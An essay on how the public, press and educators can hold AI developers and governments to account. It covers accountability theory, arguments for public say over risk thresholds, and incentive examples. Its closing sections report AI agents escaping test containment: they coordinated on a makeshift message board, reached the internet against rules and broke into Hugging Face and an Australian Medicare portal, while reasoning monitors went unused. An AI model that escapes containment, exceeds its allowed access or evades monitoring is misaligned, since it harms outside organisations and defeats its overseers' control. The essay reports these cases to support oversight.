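# The public's role in AI safety: citizens, educators and the press as checks on developers and governments

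## What does it mean for the public to check AI developers and governments?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure, or behavior their makers did not intend and cannot stop. Frontier developers and governments make most of the decisions about it. Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments set any rules those companies work under. Everyone else is affected by these decisions and has to influence them from outside.

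Developers make the first decisions about whether their models are safe. Each has its own safety policy, which typically lists the dangerous abilities it will test new models for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. The company's own staff run much of the testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and its executives decide whether the model is fit for release. Much of the policy is a voluntary commitment, which no law obliges the company to keep, so the company can also rewrite it. An opinion article in The Business Times, *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks*, claims that no other industry may judge the risks of its own products and then release them. The contrast with medicines is fair, but the claim goes too far, since most household goods reach American shops without prior government approval.

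Governments can check AI developers through laws, testing bodies and agreements. In the United States, the main laws on frontier AI come from California, Illinois and New York. According to the podcast host Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, these laws mainly cover published safety plans and tests, independent evaluations and incident reports. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, tests models by arrangement with the developers. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the trade site PPC Land, gives the federal government 30 days to review powerful models before the public can use them.

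The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between the president and six AI firms. The firms agree to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves". According to Business Standard, the government does not appoint an auditor or prescribe a testing method.

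The question of who else should have a say became more pressing in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these incidents. Company heads themselves then called for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

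### A check is not a decision

A check is an outsider's power to expose, delay or reverse a decision, or to give the decision-maker more to lose from it. It is different from the power to make the decision. A newspaper that reveals a failed safety test cannot cancel the product, but it may make the launch so embarrassing that the company cancels it.

A dispute over a draft law shows the difference. Anthropic had privately circulated a federal AI bill. By Wiblin's account, only the Commerce Secretary could have used it to stop the training of a dangerous model, by taking a detailed case to a single federal court in Washington, and any stop order would have lapsed after 45 days. After the draft leaked, critics attacked it online. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the clauses that limited what individual states may do. When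 Wiblin wrote, it had not offered to let the states keep any power to halt training. The critics made one version of the text harder for Anthropic to keep, but Anthropic still controlled the wording. Wiblin is himself a critic and urges Anthropic's staff to object, so the motives he suggests call for more caution than his sequence of events.

In political science, *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* sets two conditions for such a power. The people who hold someone to account must have information about what that person does, and they must be able to impose a penalty. Both are necessary because people who have only information can do no more than watch, and a penalty imposed without information would be unrelated to what the person did.

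The public's right to hold the powerful to account can rest on different grounds. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes a "delegation" model, in which the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power, from a "participation" model, in which they answer to those whom their actions affect. Governments fit the delegation model because voters give them power and can take it back at scheduled elections. The public did not entrust frontier developers with their power, so its claim on them rests on being affected by what they do, and it has no election in which to press that claim.

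### What citizens, journalists and teachers each bring

Citizens can penalise developers and governments by withholding their votes, their spending as customers, or their consent, for example to a chatbot in a child's classroom or a data centre at the edge of town. But they mostly lack information about how a model behaves, because the company that built it holds the evidence.

Reporters can uncover facts that a company or ministry would have preferred to keep private, but they cannot fine a developer or remove a minister. Their stories have an effect only if readers, investors, staff or legislators act on them, and those people can act sensibly only if they can tell a serious finding from a trivial one. Teachers, universities and libraries help by teaching AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI, judge it and take part in decisions about it.

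The groups overlap. An engineer at a frontier developer is also a citizen, with unusually good information but a job they could lose by speaking out. Campaign groups, charities and trade unions organise scattered citizens into groups that a company has to answer. The World Economic Forum's *Civil society can help ensure AI benefits us all. Here's how* described such organisations in 2021 as the third leg of a stool, beside government and business, but noted that many had only recently begun to engage with AI.

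### The routes from outside

Grant and Keohane (2016) use a table to sort forms of accountability by who holds whom to account and what the accountable party can lose. The same criteria work for sorting the ways people outside AI companies and governments can hold them to account.

| Route | Who comes under pressure | What that party stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing facts | Developers and officials | Reputation, and the trust of staff, customers and voters |
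| Withdrawing custom, capital or labour | Developers | Revenue, cheap finance, skilled recruits |
| Suing | Developers and government agencies | Money, freedom to act, the secrecy of internal documents |
| Voting and lobbying | Elected officials, and developers through them | Office for the official; a free hand for the developer |
| Teaching | Nobody directly | For anyone making weak claims, an audience that cannot judge them |
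| Deliberating when invited | The body that issued the invitation | Credibility, if it ignores the answer |

Exposure supports most of the other routes. Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test the previous May. KTVU reported that the disclosure followed an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Exposure can also seriously harm the person who attempts it. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, and Wiblin cites *Journal* reporting that the firings resulted from an investigation of leaks. OpenAI cited a breach of trust but did not say exactly what it was.

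Workers may put more pressure on a developer than customers do, because a leading researcher is harder to replace than one subscriber among millions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei is a chief executive describing the success of his own strategy, and he gives no examples. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice Anthropic admires, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

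Investors can withdraw too. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81 billion, so it now has shareholders who can sell if they dislike a decision. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it would delay training its next model, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what shareholders think about safety.

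Unlike a boycott or a bad headline, a lawsuit can force the loser to comply. Grant and Keohane write that legal penalties range from restrictions of authority to criminal punishment. Courts can also make a company hand over internal papers, which reporters can then use. But courts usually require a claimant who has already been harmed or will be very soon, which makes it much easier for a family with a grievance about a chatbot to sue than for people worried about a disaster that has not happened. A statute can let more people sue. Wiblin suggested that Anthropic's draft bill should let state attorneys general, as well as the Commerce Secretary, ask for an order to stop dangerous training, so that the power would not depend on one official.

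Voters sometimes decide a matter directly. In the November 2026 midterm elections, residents of ten US states voted on local questions about data centres, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* counted 44 results out of 45 in favour of new restrictions or against new building. Turning votes into a rule about AI models takes many more steps. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster and, if the president vetoes it, 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House.

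Companies use this route as well, often with more money and better access. An earlier draft of the June executive order allowed 90 days for the review of new models. Trump put off signing it after industry pushback, according to Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, and the final version allowed 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final version as an important step. Some of the money goes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC. Its president, Greg Brockman, has supported one called Leading the Future, in what the company describes as a personal capacity.

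Teaching is the slowest route and never forces a particular decision. Any effect it has is on how well people use the other routes.

Public deliberation depends on someone inviting people to take part. It usually takes the form of a mini-public, a group of ordinary people, generally chosen by lot to mirror the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Whoever convenes the group also frames the question and decides what to do with the recommendations. Critics call a consultation participation-washing when it is held for appearance's sake and has no effect on the decision.

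An appeal to "society" may not invite the public to take part. In a November 2026 post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that society would soon have to decide how far AI may surpass people in intelligence. The company's accompanying proposal relied on standards that AI laboratories would agree among themselves. It gave governments no specific role and left open who would verify compliance, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted. In an essay published the same day, Amodei called for the limits to be set in law.

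### How to tell whether pressure worked

Attribution means showing that public pressure caused a change, rather than something else that happened at the time. Campaigners often claim credit for changes that companies say they had intended to make anyway. The midterms show how hard attribution can be. In one poll, 56% of voters named AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but larger shares named corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war or immigration enforcement, and some people in the industry read the election result as a verdict on Trump. Even the Center for AI Safety, which favours regulation, called the effect of AI on those races unclear.

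Three tests help to sort such claims.

- **Timing.** Did the change follow the pressure? If the company had already fixed its plans before anyone complained, the complaint did not cause them. The test can miss real influence, though, because a company that expects an outcry may change course before it starts.
- **Testimony.** Do documents or witnesses name the pressure as a reason? Internal papers from the time are worth more than later interviews, since both sides have a motive to tidy the story.
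- **Rival explanations.** Would a competitor's move, a lawsuit or a technical failure have produced the same change without the pressure? This is the hardest to answer, because it concerns something that never happened.

In an invented case, a company plans an April launch for an assistant that makes phone calls for its owner. In early March a newspaper reports that the assistant rang strangers during trials, and 200,000 people sign a petition. Two weeks later the company postpones the launch by thirteen weeks. The report and petition account for only about three of those weeks. Engineering records from the same fortnight show that the assistant was dropping one call in five and that the repair alone would have delayed the launch by ten weeks, so the company would have missed April anyway. Without those records, public pressure could appear to explain the whole delay, because the postponement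 came soon after the report and petition, and an email that emerges in a later court case has the head of product writing that the company cannot launch amid such coverage.

Real cases seldom come with an email showing why a developer changed course. When Anthropic put off the early training of its next model from November 2026 to January, the Associated Press noted that pressure on the industry had been mounting for months, so the timing is consistent with pressure having played a part. Amodei denied that any specific security incident or concern lay behind the decision and said that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He neither credited outside pressure nor ruled it out. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic wanted the weeks to move technical staff to safety projects and set up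 better-protected computing systems, and it may have had its own reasons for doing both. So far, the evidence shows that the delay came after public pressure, but not that the pressure caused it.

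## Why should AI safety be decided by more than engineers and officials?

Even if public pressure changed a company's plans, that would not show that the public should have such influence. Engineers know far more than most people about how AI models work, and officials usually know more about writing and enforcing rules. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which argues for giving the public more power over AI, agrees that non-experts should not make technical decisions, just as nobody wants an untrained person to diagnose them. Anyone who wants outsiders to have a say must therefore show that safety decisions require something technical knowledge does not supply. There are four arguments for this, and they justify very different amounts of public power.

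All four concern who governs AI. Technology companies often use "democratising AI" to mean letting more people use or build it. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats this as a separate matter and suggests calling it "broad accessibility" instead.

### The value judgement in "safe enough"

1. To call a system safe enough is to decide that some chance of harm is acceptable.
2. Data can show how large the chance is, but not how large a chance is acceptable.
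3. Engineers and officials have no special authority over what is acceptable.
4. So they should not settle alone whether a system is safe enough.

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic defence of the second premise in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists never completely verify a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking a drug for a lethal ingredient should demand much more certainty than someone checking belt buckles for defects. A scientist who tests at the 5% level makes the same kind of choice. She accepts a one-in-twenty chance of finding an effect when there is none, and no experiment shows that this is the right threshold. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk.

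In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examining the same rat liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes needless regulation more likely, while leaving them out makes it more likely that people will be poisoned. AI testers face a similar choice when a model gives half of a dangerous answer and they must mark it pass or fail.

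Two groups can agree on every probability and still be right to decide differently. Suppose the councils of two counties with the same population, roads and hospitals are considering the same AI system for dispatching ambulances. Both accept the engineers' estimate that, over a year, the system has a 99% chance of working and saving five lives, and a 1% chance of breaking down and killing 100 people. The first council counts every death equally. It expects to save 4.95 lives (99% of 5) and lose 1 (1% of 100), so it buys the system. Residents of the second county believe that a public body does a worse wrong when it installs a machine that kills people than when its ambulances are slow. Their council counts each death from a breakdown as ten, which raises the expected loss to 10, so it rejects the system.

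In general, buying the system makes sense when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pwH*, where *p* is the chance of a breakdown, *B* is the lives saved if the system works, *H* is the lives lost if it breaks down, and *w* is the weight a council puts on those losses. This means *p* must be below *B*/(*B* + *wH*). The first council will accept a breakdown risk of up to about 4.8%, the second only about 0.5%. More testing could change the 1% estimate, but it could not determine what *w* should be for either council.

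Frontier developers already choose how much harm to count as severe, and their choices differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI set its threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the twelve documented how it had arrived at its tolerance for risk, and almost none described seeking outside guidance or public input. The study scored only published documents, so it would have missed anything a company did privately, and companies revise these policies often. Still, laboratory results could not explain why the two companies'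 thresholds differ so much.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a way to certify AI systems. Certification cannot start until someone outside the developer has set the acceptable failure rate through public deliberation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists setting such criteria among the field's unsolved problems and includes affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

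Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected to Rudner that scientists need only report the probability and can leave the decision to somebody else. Rudner had foreseen this objection and answered that scientists who report a probability have already accepted a hypothesis about what it is. Critics find this answer too hasty. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (online 2022) concedes that the critics had a point but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem, because if Jeffrey is right, the value judgement passes to whoever acts on the estimate, and a frontier developer both makes the estimate and acts on it.

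The third premise is easier to attack, because moral philosophers may have the authority over values that engineers lack. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call relying on such experts the epistocratic approach, from the Greek for rule by those who know. They point out that reasonable people and respected moral theories disagree, so no expert can prove that the chosen rules are correct. But this disagreement doesn't by itself justify giving the choice to the public. An expert could rate each option under every moral theory, weight the ratings by how likely each theory is to be true, and choose the option with the highest total, a method philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. The value-judgement argument therefore defeats the engineers' claim to decide alone, but we need another argument to establish who should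 decide with them or instead of them.

### Risks that other people chose

1. People have a claim to a say in whether others may expose them to serious danger.
2. The worst failures of frontier AI would harm people who never bought or used it.
3. So those people have a claim to a say in how much of that danger developers may create.

The first premise is a version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what gets decided, which depends on who takes part. He concluded that the principle should cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most subjects means nearly everybody in the world. That scope is absurd for a town's parking charges, but it closely matches the group of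 people endangered by an AI model that could help someone start a pandemic.

That makes the principle very hard to apply. Americans are about one in twenty-five of the world's people, so even a fair American vote on frontier AI would exclude most of those at risk. The principle also doesn't specify how much say people should have. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and pedestrians have speed limits, courts and compulsory insurance rather than a veto over traffic. Compensation may be an adequate substitute for a say when the harm is a broken leg, but it is no use to someone who is killed.

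Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, defend democratizing AI on grounds that do not depend on better results. They borrow the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no power in return. On that view, developers should listen to the people they affect even if listening does not improve the product.

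Wielinga and Buijsman cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues as evidence that people care about this. The experiment used an algorithm that divided goods among members of a group. Participants thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss the division and change it, but not when its rules were explained to them. Even so, 80% of the groups left the division unchanged, and Wielinga and Buijsman admit that participants may simply have discovered that it was good. The experiment also measured whether people felt fairly treated, and a company might produce that feeling while giving up very little control.

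### Knowledge that experts lack

1. Making a system safe requires knowing how people will live and work with it.
2. The people affected have some of this knowledge and the designers do not.
3. So designers and regulators should ask them.

The best-known evidence comes from sheep farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986 rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the hills, and in June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that the forecast was based on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which keep plants from absorbing it. In the acid peat of the Cumbrian fells, the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating it. Restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012.

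The scientists also misjudged the sheep. Advisers suggested feeding them straw, which the farmers knew hill sheep would not eat. Researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to open fell would lose condition in pens, and the researchers later abandoned the trial. Only the errors about straw and fences support the second premise, because correcting them took someone who kept sheep. A soil scientist with experience of upland peat could have corrected the error about soil.

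The same distinction applies to the best-known criticisms of a technical route to AI safety. In September 2023, while the British government was recruiting AI researchers and planning the first AI Safety Summit, the Edinburgh Futures Institute published *A shrinking path to safety* by Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh. They gave two examples of the harm that narrow expertise can do. Car engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, which left women more likely to die in crashes. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, often missed dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin. But an anatomist or a doctor might have prevented either harm, so the examples support hiring a wider range of experts at least as strongly as asking the public. Vallor and Luger come closer to a case for the public when they ask which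 technical expert could judge whether a harm to somebody else is "significant", though this repeats the value-judgement argument.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate. They said that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They also noted that companies reportedly investing heavily in AI safety were cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

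In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund objects that this widening confuses threats to human civilisation with complaints about who appears in AI-generated pictures. He is right that these problems need different evidence and remedies, and one team told to handle both might neglect either. But whether a dangerous model causes a catastrophe depends partly on who can access it and what its operators do when something goes wrong, so institutions matter even to someone who cares only about catastrophe.

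Leaving the public out can also narrow the questions that experts ask. In 1975 scientists and policymakers met at Asilomar, in California, to decide the future of recombinant DNA research, which transplants genes from one organism to another. Writing in The Conversation in 2023, Dietram Scheufele and colleagues said that the public had minimal input. They argued that wider participation would probably have put cost and access on the agenda alongside science and ethics, and might even have prevented today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease from being so expensive. The claim about the agenda is plausible, but the one about prices is very speculative, since half a century of patents, insurance rules and company decisions came between the meeting and the treatments.

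In 2022 the same group surveyed almost 2,200 researchers who had published on AI, and 90.3% predicted that its applications would have unintended consequences. This is good evidence that experts don't expect to foresee everything, but it doesn't show that the public would foresee what they miss. Outsiders' knowledge is most useful when it comes from experience. Parents and teachers, for example, can report how a chatbot affects a child, but no community has experience with a pathogen that hasn't been designed yet. A workshop report from Stanford Ethics in Society criticized much AI safety work for leaving out community advocacy groups, but it left open exactly what their role should be.

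### Power that nobody granted

1. Power over everyone needs a justification that the people under it can accept as equals.
2. Frontier developers are gaining such power without any public authorisation.
3. So the public has to authorise that power and set its limits.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that advanced AI may change society so deeply that it requires democratic consent. A private company making decisions for all of humanity would not have that consent, while a project run by several elected governments would have at least some. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) starts from the idea that law has authority because a political community writes it. It proposes adapting "constitutional AI", Anthropic's method of steering a model with a written list of principles, so that a public body would adopt the list openly, publish its reasons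 and revise the list through public procedures.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, rejects the second premise. He says that calls for more participation do not answer any real demand for legitimacy. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) in *Beyond Participatory AI*, he reasons that participation takes a lot of resources and needs a special justification, such as coercion, a pervasive effect on people's lives, or involvement in a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI creates none of these. A court that uses an algorithm could already coerce people, and the pervasive effects come from the institutions around the software.

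Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is now so deeply built into medicine, finance and the courts that nobody can opt out of it. That is a very broad use of the word "coercion", since nobody can opt out of electricity either. Wielinga and Buijsman's reply on pervasive effects is narrower and better. They argue that search engines and social networks could not exist without their algorithms, so the influence of those products cannot be attributed only to some older institution.

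Steingrüber and Baum's test is whether people have an easy alternative. An AI shopping assistant that refuses on principle to buy meat does not coerce a customer who can easily switch to another assistant or walk to a butcher, but it would if everyone had to shop through it. By this test, a chatbot's everyday behavior needs no public mandate while users can choose a rival, and breaking up monopolies might do more good than holding a vote. But people cannot avoid a catastrophe by switching products. An engineered disease threatens someone who has never used a chatbot as much as someone who uses one every day. Himmelreich's objection is therefore fairly strong against demands for the public to help design ordinary AI products, but weak against a public limit on catastrophic risk.

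Democratic approval is hard to get. Steingrüber and Baum note that somebody has to choose the rules for voting or discussion before either can begin, and people may reasonably reject those rules. They also worry that a deeply divided public could agree only on principles too thin to regulate anything.

### The case for leaving it to experts

Himmelreich also argues that public participation would duplicate existing institutions and take time and money that the people most at risk often lack, so better-off people would dominate. He thinks it would produce moral oversights of its own and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to demand it. He wants the agencies and executives that already make public decisions to become more democratic, and he does not want companies to decide everything.

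In response to the objection about cost, *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities already pay for consultation on roads and buildings, and that the expense should be compared with the cost of a harmful system. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants, and Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everybody. These are reasonable answers about cost, but they don't address the objection about duplication. Where a competent agency already answers to an elected legislature, Himmelreich's remedy looks better than a new public forum. But American frontier AI doesn't fit this description well, because the White House accord is only voluntary.

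Jason Brennan's objection applies to elections as well as forums. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that a single vote almost never changes a result, so citizens have little reason to inform themselves, and that many who do follow politics behave like sports fans. He believes people have a right to competent, good-faith decisions on important matters. On this view, the argument from imposed risk supports the opposite conclusion, because a person whose life depends on an AI safety rule has a strong interest in keeping ignorant people from influencing it.

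Defenders of democracy sometimes cite Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter has a better than even chance of being right, and voters judge independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows. With a 60% chance each, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98%. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, so on a technical question that most people misunderstand, a larger electorate would make a wrong decision more likely. Steingrüber and Baum add that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, and that supporters of expert rule could apply the theorem to a vote among experts.

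A better reply is to divide the decision, and *The urban right to AI* proposes that residents set objectives and acceptable risks while experts work within those limits. *Democratic AI is Possible* adds that citizens' assemblies have reached informed decisions on similarly complex subjects after hearing from specialists, though this claim depends on those assemblies' record. Brennan could fairly respond that ends and means are hard to separate, because people cannot choose sensibly between risks without some idea of what each would involve. His objection therefore justifies giving citizens time and evidence before they decide, and it counts heavily against a snap referendum, but it does not show that engineers' values are better than other people's.

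Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, worries more about fear than about ignorance. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that people judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example, and that when an outcome is frightening enough they pay little attention to how unlikely it is. Governments that follow public alarm may then spend heavily on a small risk and neglect a larger one. He would give a large role to specialists who compare costs and benefits.

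This is a serious problem for the second ambulance council. Its tenfold weight might reflect a considered belief about what public bodies owe people, or a lingering reaction to a horrifying news report. Officials could test this by showing residents the expected deaths under each option and asking them again a few months later. If residents still support the weight, officials have no technical ground for overruling them. Sunstein himself wants governments to respect people's informed values while correcting their factual mistakes. Experts' judgment can be distorted too, especially when their employer will profit from the release.

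The hardest objection to answer is that public involvement could weaken security. If a model helps a tester plan a biological attack, publishing the details could help real attackers. When a company finds a flaw that hackers are already exploiting, it may have only hours to respond, while a public consultation takes months. Governments also fear that an open process would show rivals what their country's models can do, or slow domestic developers while foreign ones carry on.

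Tech Policy Press replies that even a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would pay for quick public input. That may be so, but the public still can't debate evidence it isn't allowed to see. A stronger answer is for a legislature to decide in public, months ahead, what level of danger requires a developer to stop. A few people with security clearance can then decide within hours whether a particular model has reached it. Parliaments already oversee intelligence agencies through small committees that hear secret evidence. The weakness of this arrangement is that other people have to trust the committee, and officials can use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts as easily as dangerous ones. Security is therefore a much better reason to withhold some evidence from the public than to withhold the rules.

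### Decision, check or consultation

The arguments from value judgement and legitimacy support a public decision only when combined. The first doesn't establish who should replace the engineers, and the second doesn't identify which choices are too important for a company to make. Together they imply that the public should decide how much catastrophic risk anyone may impose on everyone else. An elected legislature can do this by writing a limit into law before developers test their models, and specialists can then judge whether a given model stays within it. Neither argument requires a referendum or a public vote on each release.

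The fact that AI puts people at risk justifies, on its own, giving them a way to check the decision-makers, but not a share in the decisions. A family in Peru could die in a pandemic that an American model helped to start, but it has no vote in American elections, and no institution exists in which everyone at risk could decide together. The family can still benefit if reporters expose what a developer is doing, or if Peru's government penalizes dangerous conduct by closing its market to the product. The objection that the public knows too little about AI is also weaker against a check than against a share in decisions, because people can see that a company has broken a limit it published without understanding how its model works.

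The gaps in what developers and regulators know justify only better consultation. They should find people with relevant experience, ask them while the design can still change, and tell them what happened to their advice. Maas and Moreno Inglés point out that people invited to help design an AI system often cannot refuse it altogether, which can easily turn consultation into participation-washing. But knowing about one part of a problem does not give someone authority over the rest. The Cumbrian farmers were right about straw and fences, and the researchers should have listened to them before starting the trial, but their knowledge gave them no more right than other people who eat lamb to decide how much caesium it may contain.

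## How well do developers and officials check themselves?

A public check would bring delay and expense for little benefit if developers and officials reliably stopped dangerous projects themselves. They have reasons to be careful, since a disaster could ruin a company or end a minister's career. But a company bears only part of the harm it causes, knows things about its models that outsiders don't, and worries that a rival will profit from its caution. Officials face similar problems.

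### Why a careful company may still take too much risk

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm could earn $2 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The firm would bear $20 billion of that harm, in damages and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. The firm's expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, so it expects to gain $1.8 billion. The expected loss to society as a whole is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Even if the firm's $2 billion counts as a benefit to society, the release has an expected net loss of $3 billion.

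The firm therefore gains from release whenever the chance of disaster is below 10% ($2 billion divided by $20 billion), while society gains only if it is below 0.4% ($2 billion divided by $500 billion). Between those two figures, an honest and well-informed firm that acts in its own interest will release a model it ought to hold back. Heavier damages would help only up to a point, because a court can't collect more than the firm has, and at a 1% risk the firm would hold back only if a disaster would cost it more than $200 billion. The example leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that gain came to more than $3 billion, release at a 1% risk would be the right choice, so a developer who believes its product is enormously useful may take the same risk in good faith.

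Outsiders can argue with the firm about any of this only if they know about the 1%. Often only the firm has run the tests, and it has an obvious motive to keep a bad result quiet. Information can also get stuck inside the firm when one team knows about a problem that only another team can fix.

Competition makes matters worse. Suppose two such firms want the same $2 billion market, and three more months of testing would cut each firm's chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 0.1%. If both test, or neither does, they split the market. If only one tests, the other takes all of it. A firm that skips the tests while its rival runs them expects to make $1.8 billion. If both skip them, each expects $0.8 billion, and if both run them, each expects $0.98 billion. Skipping pays better whatever the rival does, so both skip, and each expects to make $180 million less than if both had tested. A rule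 requiring both to test would leave both better off, which may be one reason company heads who are racing each other also ask for legislation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking skills. Most of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The alert of 27 June comes from OpenAI's longer technical report, as cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

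| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | That team |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board; they decided that the test could go on | The staff on call |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident, closed some gaps and later let testing resume | The leaders of the response, who did not know about the message board |
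| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published the news | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to the break-in | OpenAI, which then told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI named itself | Everyone |

In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face blamed the breach of its systems on "an autonomous AI agent system" without saying whose it was. By then it had gone to law enforcement, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For five days, Hugging Face had told the public more about the breach than OpenAI, whose models were behind it.

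OpenAI had enough information to act before the break-in, but the people who had it were not running the response in July. The company admits that it should have reacted faster to the early signals. It has since written clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who may stop a test. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, the company now expects them to pause the work.

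A second weakness was that OpenAI protected its internal tests less well than its products. It did not run its existing monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The company had a legitimate reason to use fewer safeguards, since it wanted to find out what the models could do. But the cost example also applies here, because a flaw in a product drives customers away, while most of the harm from agents escaping a test falls on others.

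To its credit, OpenAI published all this itself. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study dangerous behavior in AI models, released an independent investigation. It's hard to know how much of OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no U.S. law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, even though some state laws on frontier AI cover incident reports. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, and state attorneys general had begun asking OpenAI to preserve its documents.

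### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia took much longer to become known. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

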